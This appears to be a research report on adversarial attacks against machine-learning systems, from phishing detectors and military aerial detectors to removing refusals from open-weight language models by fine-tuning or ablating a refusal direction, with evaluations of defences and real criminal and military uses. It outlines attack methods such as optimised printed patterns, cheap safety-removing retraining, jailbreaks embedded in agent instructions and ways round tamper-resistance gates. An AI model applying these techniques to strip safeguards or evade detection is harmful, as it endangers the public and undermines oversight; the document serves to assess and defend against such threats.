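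The structure of real systems is another obstacle. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, which mix machine learning with other methods, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The result is delayed, and the attacker may not know which layer caught the spam, or even that a model was involved. This makes it hard to build a surrogate from the system's responses and to tell whether an attack has transferred.

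The evidence on spam and phishing is good, and there criminals can make many attempts cheaply and need only a few to work. But the phishing data may be biased against finding gradient attacks, because it contains only samples the detector was uncertain about. Finlayson and colleagues found that an adversarial example can leave a model completely confident in the wrong answer, so a phishing page of this kind might never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a negative, and call for better ways to recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

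Later writers have sometimes overstated the phishing result. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the samples as more than 9,000 websites that evaded a commercial detector, and takes them as a sign that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. But it acknowledges that these attackers rely on their knowledge of phishing and may work quite differently from researchers who attack image models.

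Little had changed by May 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of models that watch computer networks for intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. It also argues that real attackers lack white-box access to such models, and that network data is hard to alter freely because its features depend on one another. The argument about access seems the weaker of the two, since Gmail was running Magika's public weights.

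Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as a case where using gradients would be easier. Changing a few bytes to misdirect a file takes much less work than disguising malware so that a specialised scanner misses it. The general rule can therefore have exceptions, but this isn't evidence that criminals have found one, because the attackers in the study were some of the world's leading experts on adversarial examples and worked with Gmail's own staff.

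Criminals have defeated face recognition by simpler means. In 2021 Chinese prosecutors described how two people had bought photographs and personal details, turned the photographs into moving videos, and fed the videos to a government tax system's face check through a modified phone. They used the accounts they gained this way to issue fake invoices worth about 500 million yuan, or $76 million. Unlike the Proofpoint, Cylance and NeuralHash cases, this was an incident. The fraudsters didn't need to know anything about the model's weights, because the model worked as designed when they gave it a convincing picture of the right person.

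Fraud scoring, in which a bank's model rates each payment for risk, seems to follow the same pattern. Thieves commonly test stolen card numbers with small purchases to see which the bank accepts. They could in theory use the results to train a surrogate and plan larger purchases, but nobody has publicly reported a criminal doing so. A bank usually reveals only whether a payment went through and may block the card after a few attempts, so collecting enough results would be slow and expensive.

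The argument that attackers prefer simpler means rests on cost, which can change. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, has said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not calculating an adversarial example. AI systems that write software could make such tools much cheaper, and criminals might then use gradients even where guessing still works.

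## Misleading military detection systems

Armed forces use object detectors to search drone and satellite images for vehicles, aircraft and people. A detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a confidence score. The software usually shows only boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.5. An enemy who knows the detector's weights could try to use them to design a printed pattern that lowers a vehicle's score below that threshold. Researchers have published tests of such patterns on aerial images since at least 2020, mostly in simulation.

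### One pattern for every photograph

An attacker who alters a medical scan can adjust every pixel of the finished image. A military attacker can rarely edit the enemy's images, but can change what is in front of the enemy's camera. This is much harder, because a fixed printed pattern has to keep working while the drone carrying the camera climbs, turns and flies from sunlight into shade. Printers also can't reproduce every colour, and cameras blur fine detail.

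The attacker therefore looks for the pattern that works best on average. In a simplified version of the formula that Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used, the attacker chooses the pattern δ that minimises

E[D(x′)] + w · R(δ)

Here δ is the set of colours in the printed pattern, and x′ is a simulated photograph of a vehicle carrying it. D(x′) is the detector's confidence that the vehicle is there, so a low D means a large error. E is the average over many simulated photographs that differ in scene, distance, angle, light and colour distortion from the printer and camera, a method called expectation over transformation. R(δ) is a penalty for patterns that a printer could not reproduce or a camera could not resolve, and w sets how much that penalty counts. An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient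 of the whole expression and use it to improve the pattern in small steps.

One pattern might lower a vehicle's score to 0.1 from a height of 20 metres but leave it at 0.9 from 60 metres, while another lowers it to 0.4 and 0.45 at the same heights. The second has the lower average (0.425 against 0.5) and hides the vehicle at both heights, although the first works better at 20 metres. A pattern with a low average can still fail at one height. A third pattern that produced scores of 0 and 0.6 would have the lowest average, but the detector would still find the vehicle from 60 metres.

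Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this compromise weakens the attack. They used 24 simulated overhead views and a segmentation model, which labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they calculated a separate pattern for each view, the model missed the vehicle in all 24. A single printable pattern for every vehicle and view succeeded in only 10. Simulating varied conditions still helps the attacker. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothing to hide people from drones, and their success rate in simulation fell from 93% to 59% when they left out changes in the person's apparent size.

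### Tests on aerial images

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, an early study, den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) digitally inserted patterns into pictures of aircraft but did not print the patterns. A pattern much smaller than the aircraft could hide the whole aircraft from a detector, while random noise of similar size had much less effect.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had fine-tuned to find cars. They filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone, then ran the videos through the detector. Woo and Lee (2026) attacked the same kind of detector in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Some of the results below use average precision, which combines how many objects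 a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

| Study | Detector and target | Setting | Attacker's knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | YOLOv3, cars | Printed, filmed from 40 and 60 metres | White-box | Confidence scores fell by 25% to 80% |
| Woo and Lee | YOLOv3, cars | Digital | White-box | Average precision fell from 56% to 6% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | RetinaNet, vehicles | Simulated | White-box | Missed 5.1% of vehicles, against 3.4% with an ordinary design of the same size |
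| Shrestha and colleagues | YOLOv8n, vehicles | Simulated | Transferred | Missed 4.1%, against 3.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, people | Simulated | White-box | Missed 93% of people |
| Yan and colleagues | Seven other detectors, people | Simulated | Transferred from Faster R-CNN | Missed 40% to 96% |

Du and colleagues measured falls in confidence, and a lower score does not always hide a car. A car that scored 0.9 without a pattern would still score about 0.67 after a 25% fall, well above the usual threshold. In the drone test, confidence fell by 25%, 49% and 79% for three different cars, and the car with the largest fall was in shade and had scored lower to begin with. The researchers also calculated each pattern using hundreds of images of the same place from the same height, which an army might not have.

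In Woo and Lee's test, a random pattern in the same position as the calculated one lowered average precision from 56% to 20%. Most of the fall therefore came from covering part of the car, and the calculation accounted for only 14 points more. The figures in the paper's table of outdoor results are the same as those of Du and colleagues, whom it cites. The table is therefore not a second field test, although Shrestha and colleagues treat it as independent evidence.

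Shrestha and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing every calculated pattern with an ordinary design of the same size. Across four detectors, the calculated patterns added at most 2.6 percentage points to the share of vehicles missed. They did far more damage to some segmentation models, including one whose weights the researchers had not used. That model, DeepLabv3, lost 77% of the vehicles it had previously found, compared with 17% with the ordinary design. SegFormer-B0, whose weights the researchers had used, lost 13%. The researchers note an anomaly in how many vehicles DeepLabv3 found before the attack, so its figure may not be typical.

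Shrestha and colleagues then printed the pattern and photographed it on model vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulated heights. None of 21 attempts worked. This isn't strong evidence that the pattern is ineffective, because the simulation had predicted a success rate of only 12%, and a pattern that worked 13% of the time would have a 5% chance of failing 21 times in a row. The test also provides little evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors. Shrestha and colleagues cite Hartnett and colleagues, who tested printed patterns against overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be smaller than earlier work suggested.

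Yan and colleagues report much higher success rates, but they tested an easier view. Their simulated cameras looked at people from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, as a low drone some distance away might, so most of the clothing was visible. When they calculated the pattern on YOLOv8 instead, the success rate against the other detectors ranged from 14% to 79%, so the choice of surrogate made a large difference.

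Some results that favour attackers are based on very few images. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test with a projector in which the detector missed every camouflaged vehicle, but the researchers had so few images that they considered average precision unreliable.

### Why patterns work less well in the field

Distance removes the detail a pattern depends on. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a 4.5-metre car spans about 160 pixels from 20 metres up but only 53 from 60 metres, so it covers a ninth of the area in the image. With the camera looking almost straight down, the pattern's success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 69% below 30 metres to 4% above 50 metres. The rate also fell as the camera tilted, reaching zero beyond 60 degrees from the vertical. Military drones may fly much higher but carry zoom lenses,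 so the number of pixels on the target matters more than the height.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that printed patterns tested at ground level lost their effect as the camera moved away. But the detector also became worse at finding people who carried no pattern, so ordinary concealment may be enough at long range.

A pattern's colours also affect how well it works. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer presented at a military conference, tested camouflage-like patterns digitally on images of people. In the strongest result, the detector's average precision fell from 0.70 to 0.26. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the shapes but changed the colours. Mud, dust or fading might therefore make a pattern less effective, but the researchers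 did not test this. They also state explicitly that they do not claim their patterns would hide anyone in the field.

Many military systems also combine several sensors. A pattern calculated to fool a colour camera does not hide a warm engine from a thermal camera, or a vehicle's shape from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Researchers have started to attack combinations of sensors, so adding a second one is not complete protection. *CDUPatch* (2025), for example, targets detectors that use visible and infrared images together. But each extra sensor adds conditions that the same object must meet to fool the system.

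Video gives the detector repeated chances to find a vehicle, but neighbouring frames are so similar that a pattern that works in one will often work in the next. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle in 80% of frames, and the camera records 25 frames a second. If each frame were an independent test, the chance of staying hidden for one second would be 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. The similarity between frames makes the real chance higher. Tracking software can still detect when a vehicle disappears in the middle of an open road, and Woo and Lee suggest checking for such inconsistencies.

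A person looking at the image would often see the vehicle immediately and might find the pattern suspicious. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, a 2022 study of patterns on vehicles, found that most of the patterns were easier to detect than the vehicles they were supposed to hide. A defender who knows about a pattern could train a detector to look for it. But human review helps only if someone looks at the image. According to the Fraunhofer paper, detectors are often the first stage in a chain and alert human operators to what they find. An analyst responsible for many video feeds may never examine one in which the software has found nothing.

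### GARD and SABER

Two American programmes have tried to find out how serious these attacks are. In February 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Existing defences mostly protected models against particular attacks that their designers already knew about. DARPA (2019) wanted defences against much broader classes of deception, and planned to test them in realistic scenarios.

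GARD's main public products are tools for testing. Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and check that the results hold (DARPA, 2021). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for attacking and defending models. It predates GARD, which developed it further. APRICOT is a collection of photographs of printed patterns in real surroundings, which lets researchers compare defences on the same physical examples. DARPA lists IBM, MITRE, Google Research, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies as contributors.

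DARPA has also handed some of GARD's defensive technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The field could not yet provide the guarantee in the programme's name. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* quotes programme manager Bruce Draper describing techniques for defending finished models as "brand new".

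GARD's testbed could not show what would happen to a complete military system in the field. A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a team that attacks such systems to find their weaknesses. The team can combine physical patterns with hacking and other methods. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that nobody had fully explored how an adversary might combine attacks to cause harm on the battlefield (DARPA).

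DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names two kinds of target: ground vehicles with colour cameras and lidar, and drones with colour and thermal cameras. SABER's attackers have to consider several sensors. They will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so that DARPA can examine how much access matters. This could provide the best evidence yet of how much white-box access helps against a working military system. DARPA has published SABER's aims and rules but apparently no results, and it may well keep the most useful ones secret.

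### Military systems built on commercial models

Du and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the detector's weights, which they considered realistic if the detector came from a public source or the attacker could take it apart. Whether it comes from a public source depends on what the armed forces choose to build on. In theory, an attacker might be able to take a detector apart after capturing a drone that carries it.

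Armed forces and their suppliers fine-tune commercial foundation models, which are large general-purpose models made to be adapted, for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper from the AI Now Institute and the messaging organisation Signal, argues that this creates a security problem. An adversary can use the same commercial models to look for weaknesses long before it encounters the military version. Fine-tuning and added safeguards may not remove those weaknesses, because attacks often transfer between related models.

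Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that an adversary could compromise commercial foundation models through their supply chain, by planting harmful examples in the training data or influencing the people who process it. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of data from the internet and employ many people to label it and rate the models' answers. Buyers of military equipment normally expect to trace every component to its origin, but nobody can do this for a commercial foundation model. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

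Research on aerial detectors supports the first part of the argument, although it concerns much smaller models. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who has the public model a detector is based on but not the fine-tuned weights, which they call the most practical situation for the attacker. Their defence hides the background of training images and places random patches on the objects, so that the detector learns to recognise partly covered vehicles. It raised the detector's confidence under attack by up to 0.32 compared with other defences. Fine-tuning can therefore make a detector based on a public model harder to fool if the developer plans for the attack.

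Khlaaf and colleagues overstate two points. They say research shows that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models, but success rates varied greatly between targets in tests on both medical models and aerial detectors. They also argue that keeping weights secret is futile because attackers can extract them through a model's answers, but Carlini and colleagues, whom they cite, recovered only the final layer.

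An army may choose a commercial model for its ability and cost, since matching a leading one from scratch would require comparable data, computing power and staff. Wang, Lau and colleagues note that even for a small aerial detector, a new site typically provides only hundreds of labelled images, so developers need a model already trained on a much larger collection. If the weights are open, the army can also run the model on an isolated network and inspect it without depending on the supplier.

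Wide use can make a model safer as well as easier to study. Draper compared AI security with cryptography, where experts found that letting outsiders attack a technology improves it (MeriTalk). The comparison is imperfect because developers can often repair a flawed encryption program completely, but nobody knows how to remove every adversarial example from a detector. Secrecy also carries a risk, since a model used only by the military might contain weaknesses that only the enemy has looked for.

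Khlaaf and colleagues accept that military-only models would still make mistakes and might still leak information through their answers. Separation would protect a system more against attackers who know its exact weights than against those who use surrogate models. It seems most worthwhile for systems that select targets with little human review. The extra cost would be hard to justify for a model that summarises routine documents.

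### Use in war

Nobody is publicly known to have used a pattern calculated from a model's weights in battle. DARPA writes in its description of SABER that attacks on military AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Armed forces would have good reason to keep a working pattern secret, and an enemy might never discover why its software had missed a vehicle. Secret use is therefore possible, but the weak results in published tests make widespread use unlikely.

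Ordinary military deception is common and needs no knowledge of a model's weights. Ukraine has used wooden copies of rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles, and both sides hide equipment under nets. These methods can fool people as well as machines.

The closest known case to an adversarial pattern is the car tyres that Russia laid across the wings of some of its bombers, as satellite images showed in 2023. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave tyres on wings as an example of a change that makes an aircraft hard for many computer-vision models to recognise. If Russia laid the tyres for that purpose, this was a real attempt to mislead machine vision in a war. But there is no sign that anyone used a model's weights to calculate where to put the tyres, and no public evidence that they saved an aircraft.

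## Retraining open weights for crime and military use

Criminals and armed forces who obtain a model's weights may want to use it for tasks that its developer forbids, rather than make it fail. A downloaded copy lets them retrain it to do those tasks well. This takes surprisingly little effort, but it is less clear how much the retrained models have helped anyone.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

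A language model picks up most of its knowledge while learning to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Its developer then fine-tunes it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. This second stage is much shorter and mainly changes what the model does with its knowledge, most of which stays in the weights.

Suppose the clinic never wants its screening model to flag children, because the clinic sends them all to a specialist. The clinic adds a fourth input, 1 for a child and 0 for an adult, and gives it a weight of −10. A child with the measurements (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) now has a score of 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, and the probability falls from 0.62 to almost zero. But the other weights still hold everything the model learned about the disease, so anyone with a copy can restore the probability of 0.62 by changing −10 to 0.

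A little retraining can remove most of a language model's refusals, even though no single weight controls them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of harmful requests that it fully answered rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Retraining on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened the refusals, though less. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights closed did not prevent the attack. But OpenAI could screen the data customers uploaded and shut down the retrained model, whereas nobody can do either when someone retrains a private copy.

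*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) explained part of the weakness. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. In each of 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion weights, the researchers found one pattern in these numbers that controlled refusal. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but kept most of their other abilities. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. This method needs access to the model's internals but no retraining.

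*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing.

### Tests on current open models

The broadest recent test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covered 21 open-weight models, including five with extra protection against tampering. It attacked each model in nine ways and scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score means that the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. The test counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a separate test of general knowledge and reasoning.

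Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most had 8 billion weights or fewer, but size offered no protection in a smaller set of tests, where a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 and the 8-billion version scored 0.83 under the same kind of attack.

The score doesn't measure whether dangerous instructions would work. When the researchers removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, one attack reduced one model's accuracy on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may agree to every request but be little use to a criminal.

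Some of the nine attacks retrained the model on harmless data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after this retraining and 0.85 after malicious retraining. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* mentions hospitals among the users of open models, and a hospital that fine-tunes one could weaken its refusals by training it on ordinary records. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that harmless examples alone could damage safety training, but that the effects of attacks varied greatly between models. A hospital therefore can't rely on the developer's safety results and would have to test its own version.

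People without technical skill can download a model that someone else has altered. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the creator of one free tool said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and they don't show how many users were criminals, since novelists, security researchers and curious hobbyists also download models that never refuse.

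Government testers have mostly examined open models as released, without retraining them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to act as an agent and turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

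CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, so removing its refusals would have added little for this purpose.

Careful wording can also get past refusals. In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome safety training. The model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST. Retraining is more reliable because the developer can't block it with an update, but many attackers may not need to retrain a model.

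### Leaving dangerous material out of training

One countermeasure is to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a training collection, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. According to the University of Oxford (2025), which took part in the research, the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tasks such as commonsense reasoning and science questions.

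The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models still resisted after training on as much as 300 million tokens of relevant text. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 article by UK AISI, another partner in the project, describes filtering as potentially more than ten times as effective as defences added after training. According to the article, an attacker can undo those defences in minutes with just dozens of examples.

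The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this with their own filtered models, and a search tool could supply such information. Filtering is therefore most effective against people who don't know what to look for. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing steps.

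Filtering is also harder where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. A developer can probably remove many documents about pathogens without harming a model that writes business letters. Removing everything that helps with hacking would take out much more useful knowledge, because people who repair software need to understand the same flaws as those who exploit them.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of model either. In October 2026 UK AISI reported tests on open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. Filtering left other abilities intact and removed the targeted ones, but fine-tuning could sometimes restore those. Filtering also doesn't affect unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

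### Making weights resist retraining

Other researchers try to protect the finished weights. Some use "unlearning", which trains a model to lose specific knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that such techniques have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best of these techniques.

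Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences and found that none withstood the full set of attacks. One, called TAR, lowered a Llama 3 model's worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's accuracy on the knowledge test from 45% to about 18%, so few people would choose to use the protected model. Defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack, in one case cutting the score from 0.56 to 0.07, so they may stop half-hearted attempts.

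Resistance to retraining is not enough if an attacker can reach the knowledge in another way. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two defences against retraining with attacks that involve no retraining. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 97%.

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of defence, a gate inserted after the model's last main layer. Retraining calculates a gradient backwards through the layers to determine how to change their weights. The gate leaves forward calculations unchanged but blocks the gradient when a training example looks harmful, so the example can't change the weights in the layers before the gate.

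The gate recognises harmful examples from the list of numbers, h, that the model produces for each piece of text. The developer first collects these lists for known harmful examples and builds a fixed grid of numbers, W, that turns them into something close to zero. For any new example, the gate calculates

r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list, found by squaring its numbers, adding them and taking the square root. If r is at or below a chosen threshold, the gate blocks the gradient.

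Suppose each list contains only two numbers, and the second is nearly zero in every known harmful example. The developer chooses a W that erases the first number and keeps the second. A new example with h = (3, 0.1) has r = 0.1 / 3.0, or about 0.03, while one with h = (1, 2) has r = 2 / 2.24, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.1, the gate blocks the first example and lets the second through.

Huang and colleagues tested the gate on two models, each with three collections of harmful examples. The models complied with 1% to 7% of harmful requests before retraining and 21.5% to 78% after retraining without the gate. With the gate, retraining did not change the rate in any of the six tests. The gate let every harmless example through in four tests, but blocked 21% and 31% of them in the other two. A company that retrained one of those models on its own data might lose part of the benefit of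 retraining.

The unchanged rates are weaker evidence for the defence than they seem. The researchers set the gate's threshold using the same harmful examples they then used in the attack, so the gate was bound to block them all. The researchers acknowledge that examples unlike those the developer collected can slip through and gradually wear the defence down.

Huang and colleagues also exclude attackers who delete, bypass or replace the gate, arguing that this would cost much more than ordinary retraining. This is a large exclusion, because the gate leaves the model's forward calculations unchanged and the model would work equally well without it. They suggest that a developer could merge the gate with neighbouring parts of the model to make it hard to separate, but they discuss this only in theory. They describe the result as a "partially protected" release, and it has not yet been tested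 against an attacker who can alter every weight.

### ChatBIT

The best-known military adaptation of an open-weight model is ChatBIT, which Reuters reported in November 2024. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers from three institutions described building it by fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

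ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and inform operational decisions. The researchers said that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured performance, so the claim is hard to assess. They also did not say whether the armed forces had put ChatBIT into service. The paper is therefore evidence of a laboratory demonstration, though people often cite it as proof of military use.

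Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and against its acceptable use policy, which banned military uses. It had no practical way to enforce the ban on a copy in China. Meta also called the role of a single, outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, pointed out that the researchers had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and questioned what they could have achieved with so few.

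Pineau's doubt was reasonable, even though Meta had an interest in playing the matter down. That much data can teach a model military vocabulary and the preferred form of an answer, but it probably can't turn a weak model into a good analyst. The Llama model was also well behind the frontier by the time Reuters reported on it, and China already had better models of its own.

### DeepSeek and other models in armed forces

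China's armed forces have since shown more interest in Chinese open-weight models. In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, including a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support tasks autonomously. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same.

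Tenders are good evidence that military units want to use these models, but neither a tender nor a patent shows that a product works. Speed is also a poor measure of how well a system plans, because it can assess 10,000 scenarios quickly and still assess them poorly.

The most mundane use, suggesting treatments to doctors, may be the best established. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA hospital had installed a DeepSeek model for this purpose. The hospital ran it on local servers, so patients' data stayed inside the hospital.

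Armed forces elsewhere are also interested in open-weight models. Days after the ChatBIT report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. One contractor, Scale AI, had already fine-tuned it on military doctrine and the laws of war to make Defense Llama. In an example from Scale's advertising, the model recommended bombs for an attack on a building. The Intercept showed the example to weapons experts, one of whom called the advice worthless. Scale replied that the example was hypothetical and did not represent the finished product's output.

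In November 2025 Wired reported that EdgeRunner AI, an American company, had fine-tuned an open-weight OpenAI model on military documents, and that the US Army and Air Force were about to test the fine-tuned version. It runs without an internet connection, so troops can use it when communications fail. France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral in January 2026, but the agreement may not involve open weights, because Mistral also sells closed models.

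The Cipher Brief treats the PLA's use of American open models as a reason to expect it to use stolen ones too. That is plausible, but no retrained open-weight model is publicly known to have made a difference in a battle. Open weights probably matter most to armed forces that, unlike those of China and the United States, could not train a good model themselves.

### Tools that criminals use

Criminals have sold chatbots built on open models since at least 2023. In July of that year, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, which a seller on a hacking forum advertised for writing fraudulent emails. The seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In a test, SlashNext had WormGPT write an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, and found the result persuasive. SlashNext's report did not identify any victims.

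Later products called WormGPT ran on different models. In 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, found one that used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and another that used Grok, a closed model, with instructions to ignore its safety rules. A criminal product's name is therefore poor evidence that anyone has retrained a model.

Hackers have also used open models without retraining them. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported an attack on the Ukrainian government with malware called LameHug, which used an Alibaba Qwen model to write commands for searching infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. The malware accessed the model through Hugging Face rather than a private copy, so a service provider could have cut the attackers off.

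A month later the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first ransomware powered by AI. PromptLock used an open-weight OpenAI model to write code for finding and encrypting files. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own laboratory prototype, but many reports had already described it as a criminal tool.

The clearest evidence of criminals retraining open weights concerns images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were fine-tuning open-weight image models to produce child sexual abuse images, including new images of real victims. A private copy suited these offenders because an online service could have blocked their requests and reported them to the police.

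Criminals who want a language model can also use someone else's without permission. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up in the summer of 2026 to look like an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent it the full instructions for an agent that searches for vulnerable computers, steals passwords and installs software that mines cryptocurrency. The instructions included a jailbreak meant to stop a commercial model from refusing. The attackers relied on prompts and free computing rather than retraining a model. This was a real attempt, but the decoy never carried out the instructions.

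On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is the best evidence that open models contribute to current crime, but it doesn't separate the effect of open models from that of resold access, or show how many attackers had removed a model's refusals.

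### The distance between open and closed models

How much an open model can add to security threats depends partly on how far it trails the best closed models. Testers usually measure this gap by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
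| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall ability | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, overall ability | About 6 months |

The CAISI figures come from the release dates in CAISI's assessment. The UK figure comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The other estimates come from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. The estimates use different tests, so the higher figure for October doesn't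 necessarily mean the gap in hacking grew after July.

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. The simulated network had no defenders and included a deliberate way in, so a real company should be harder to attack.

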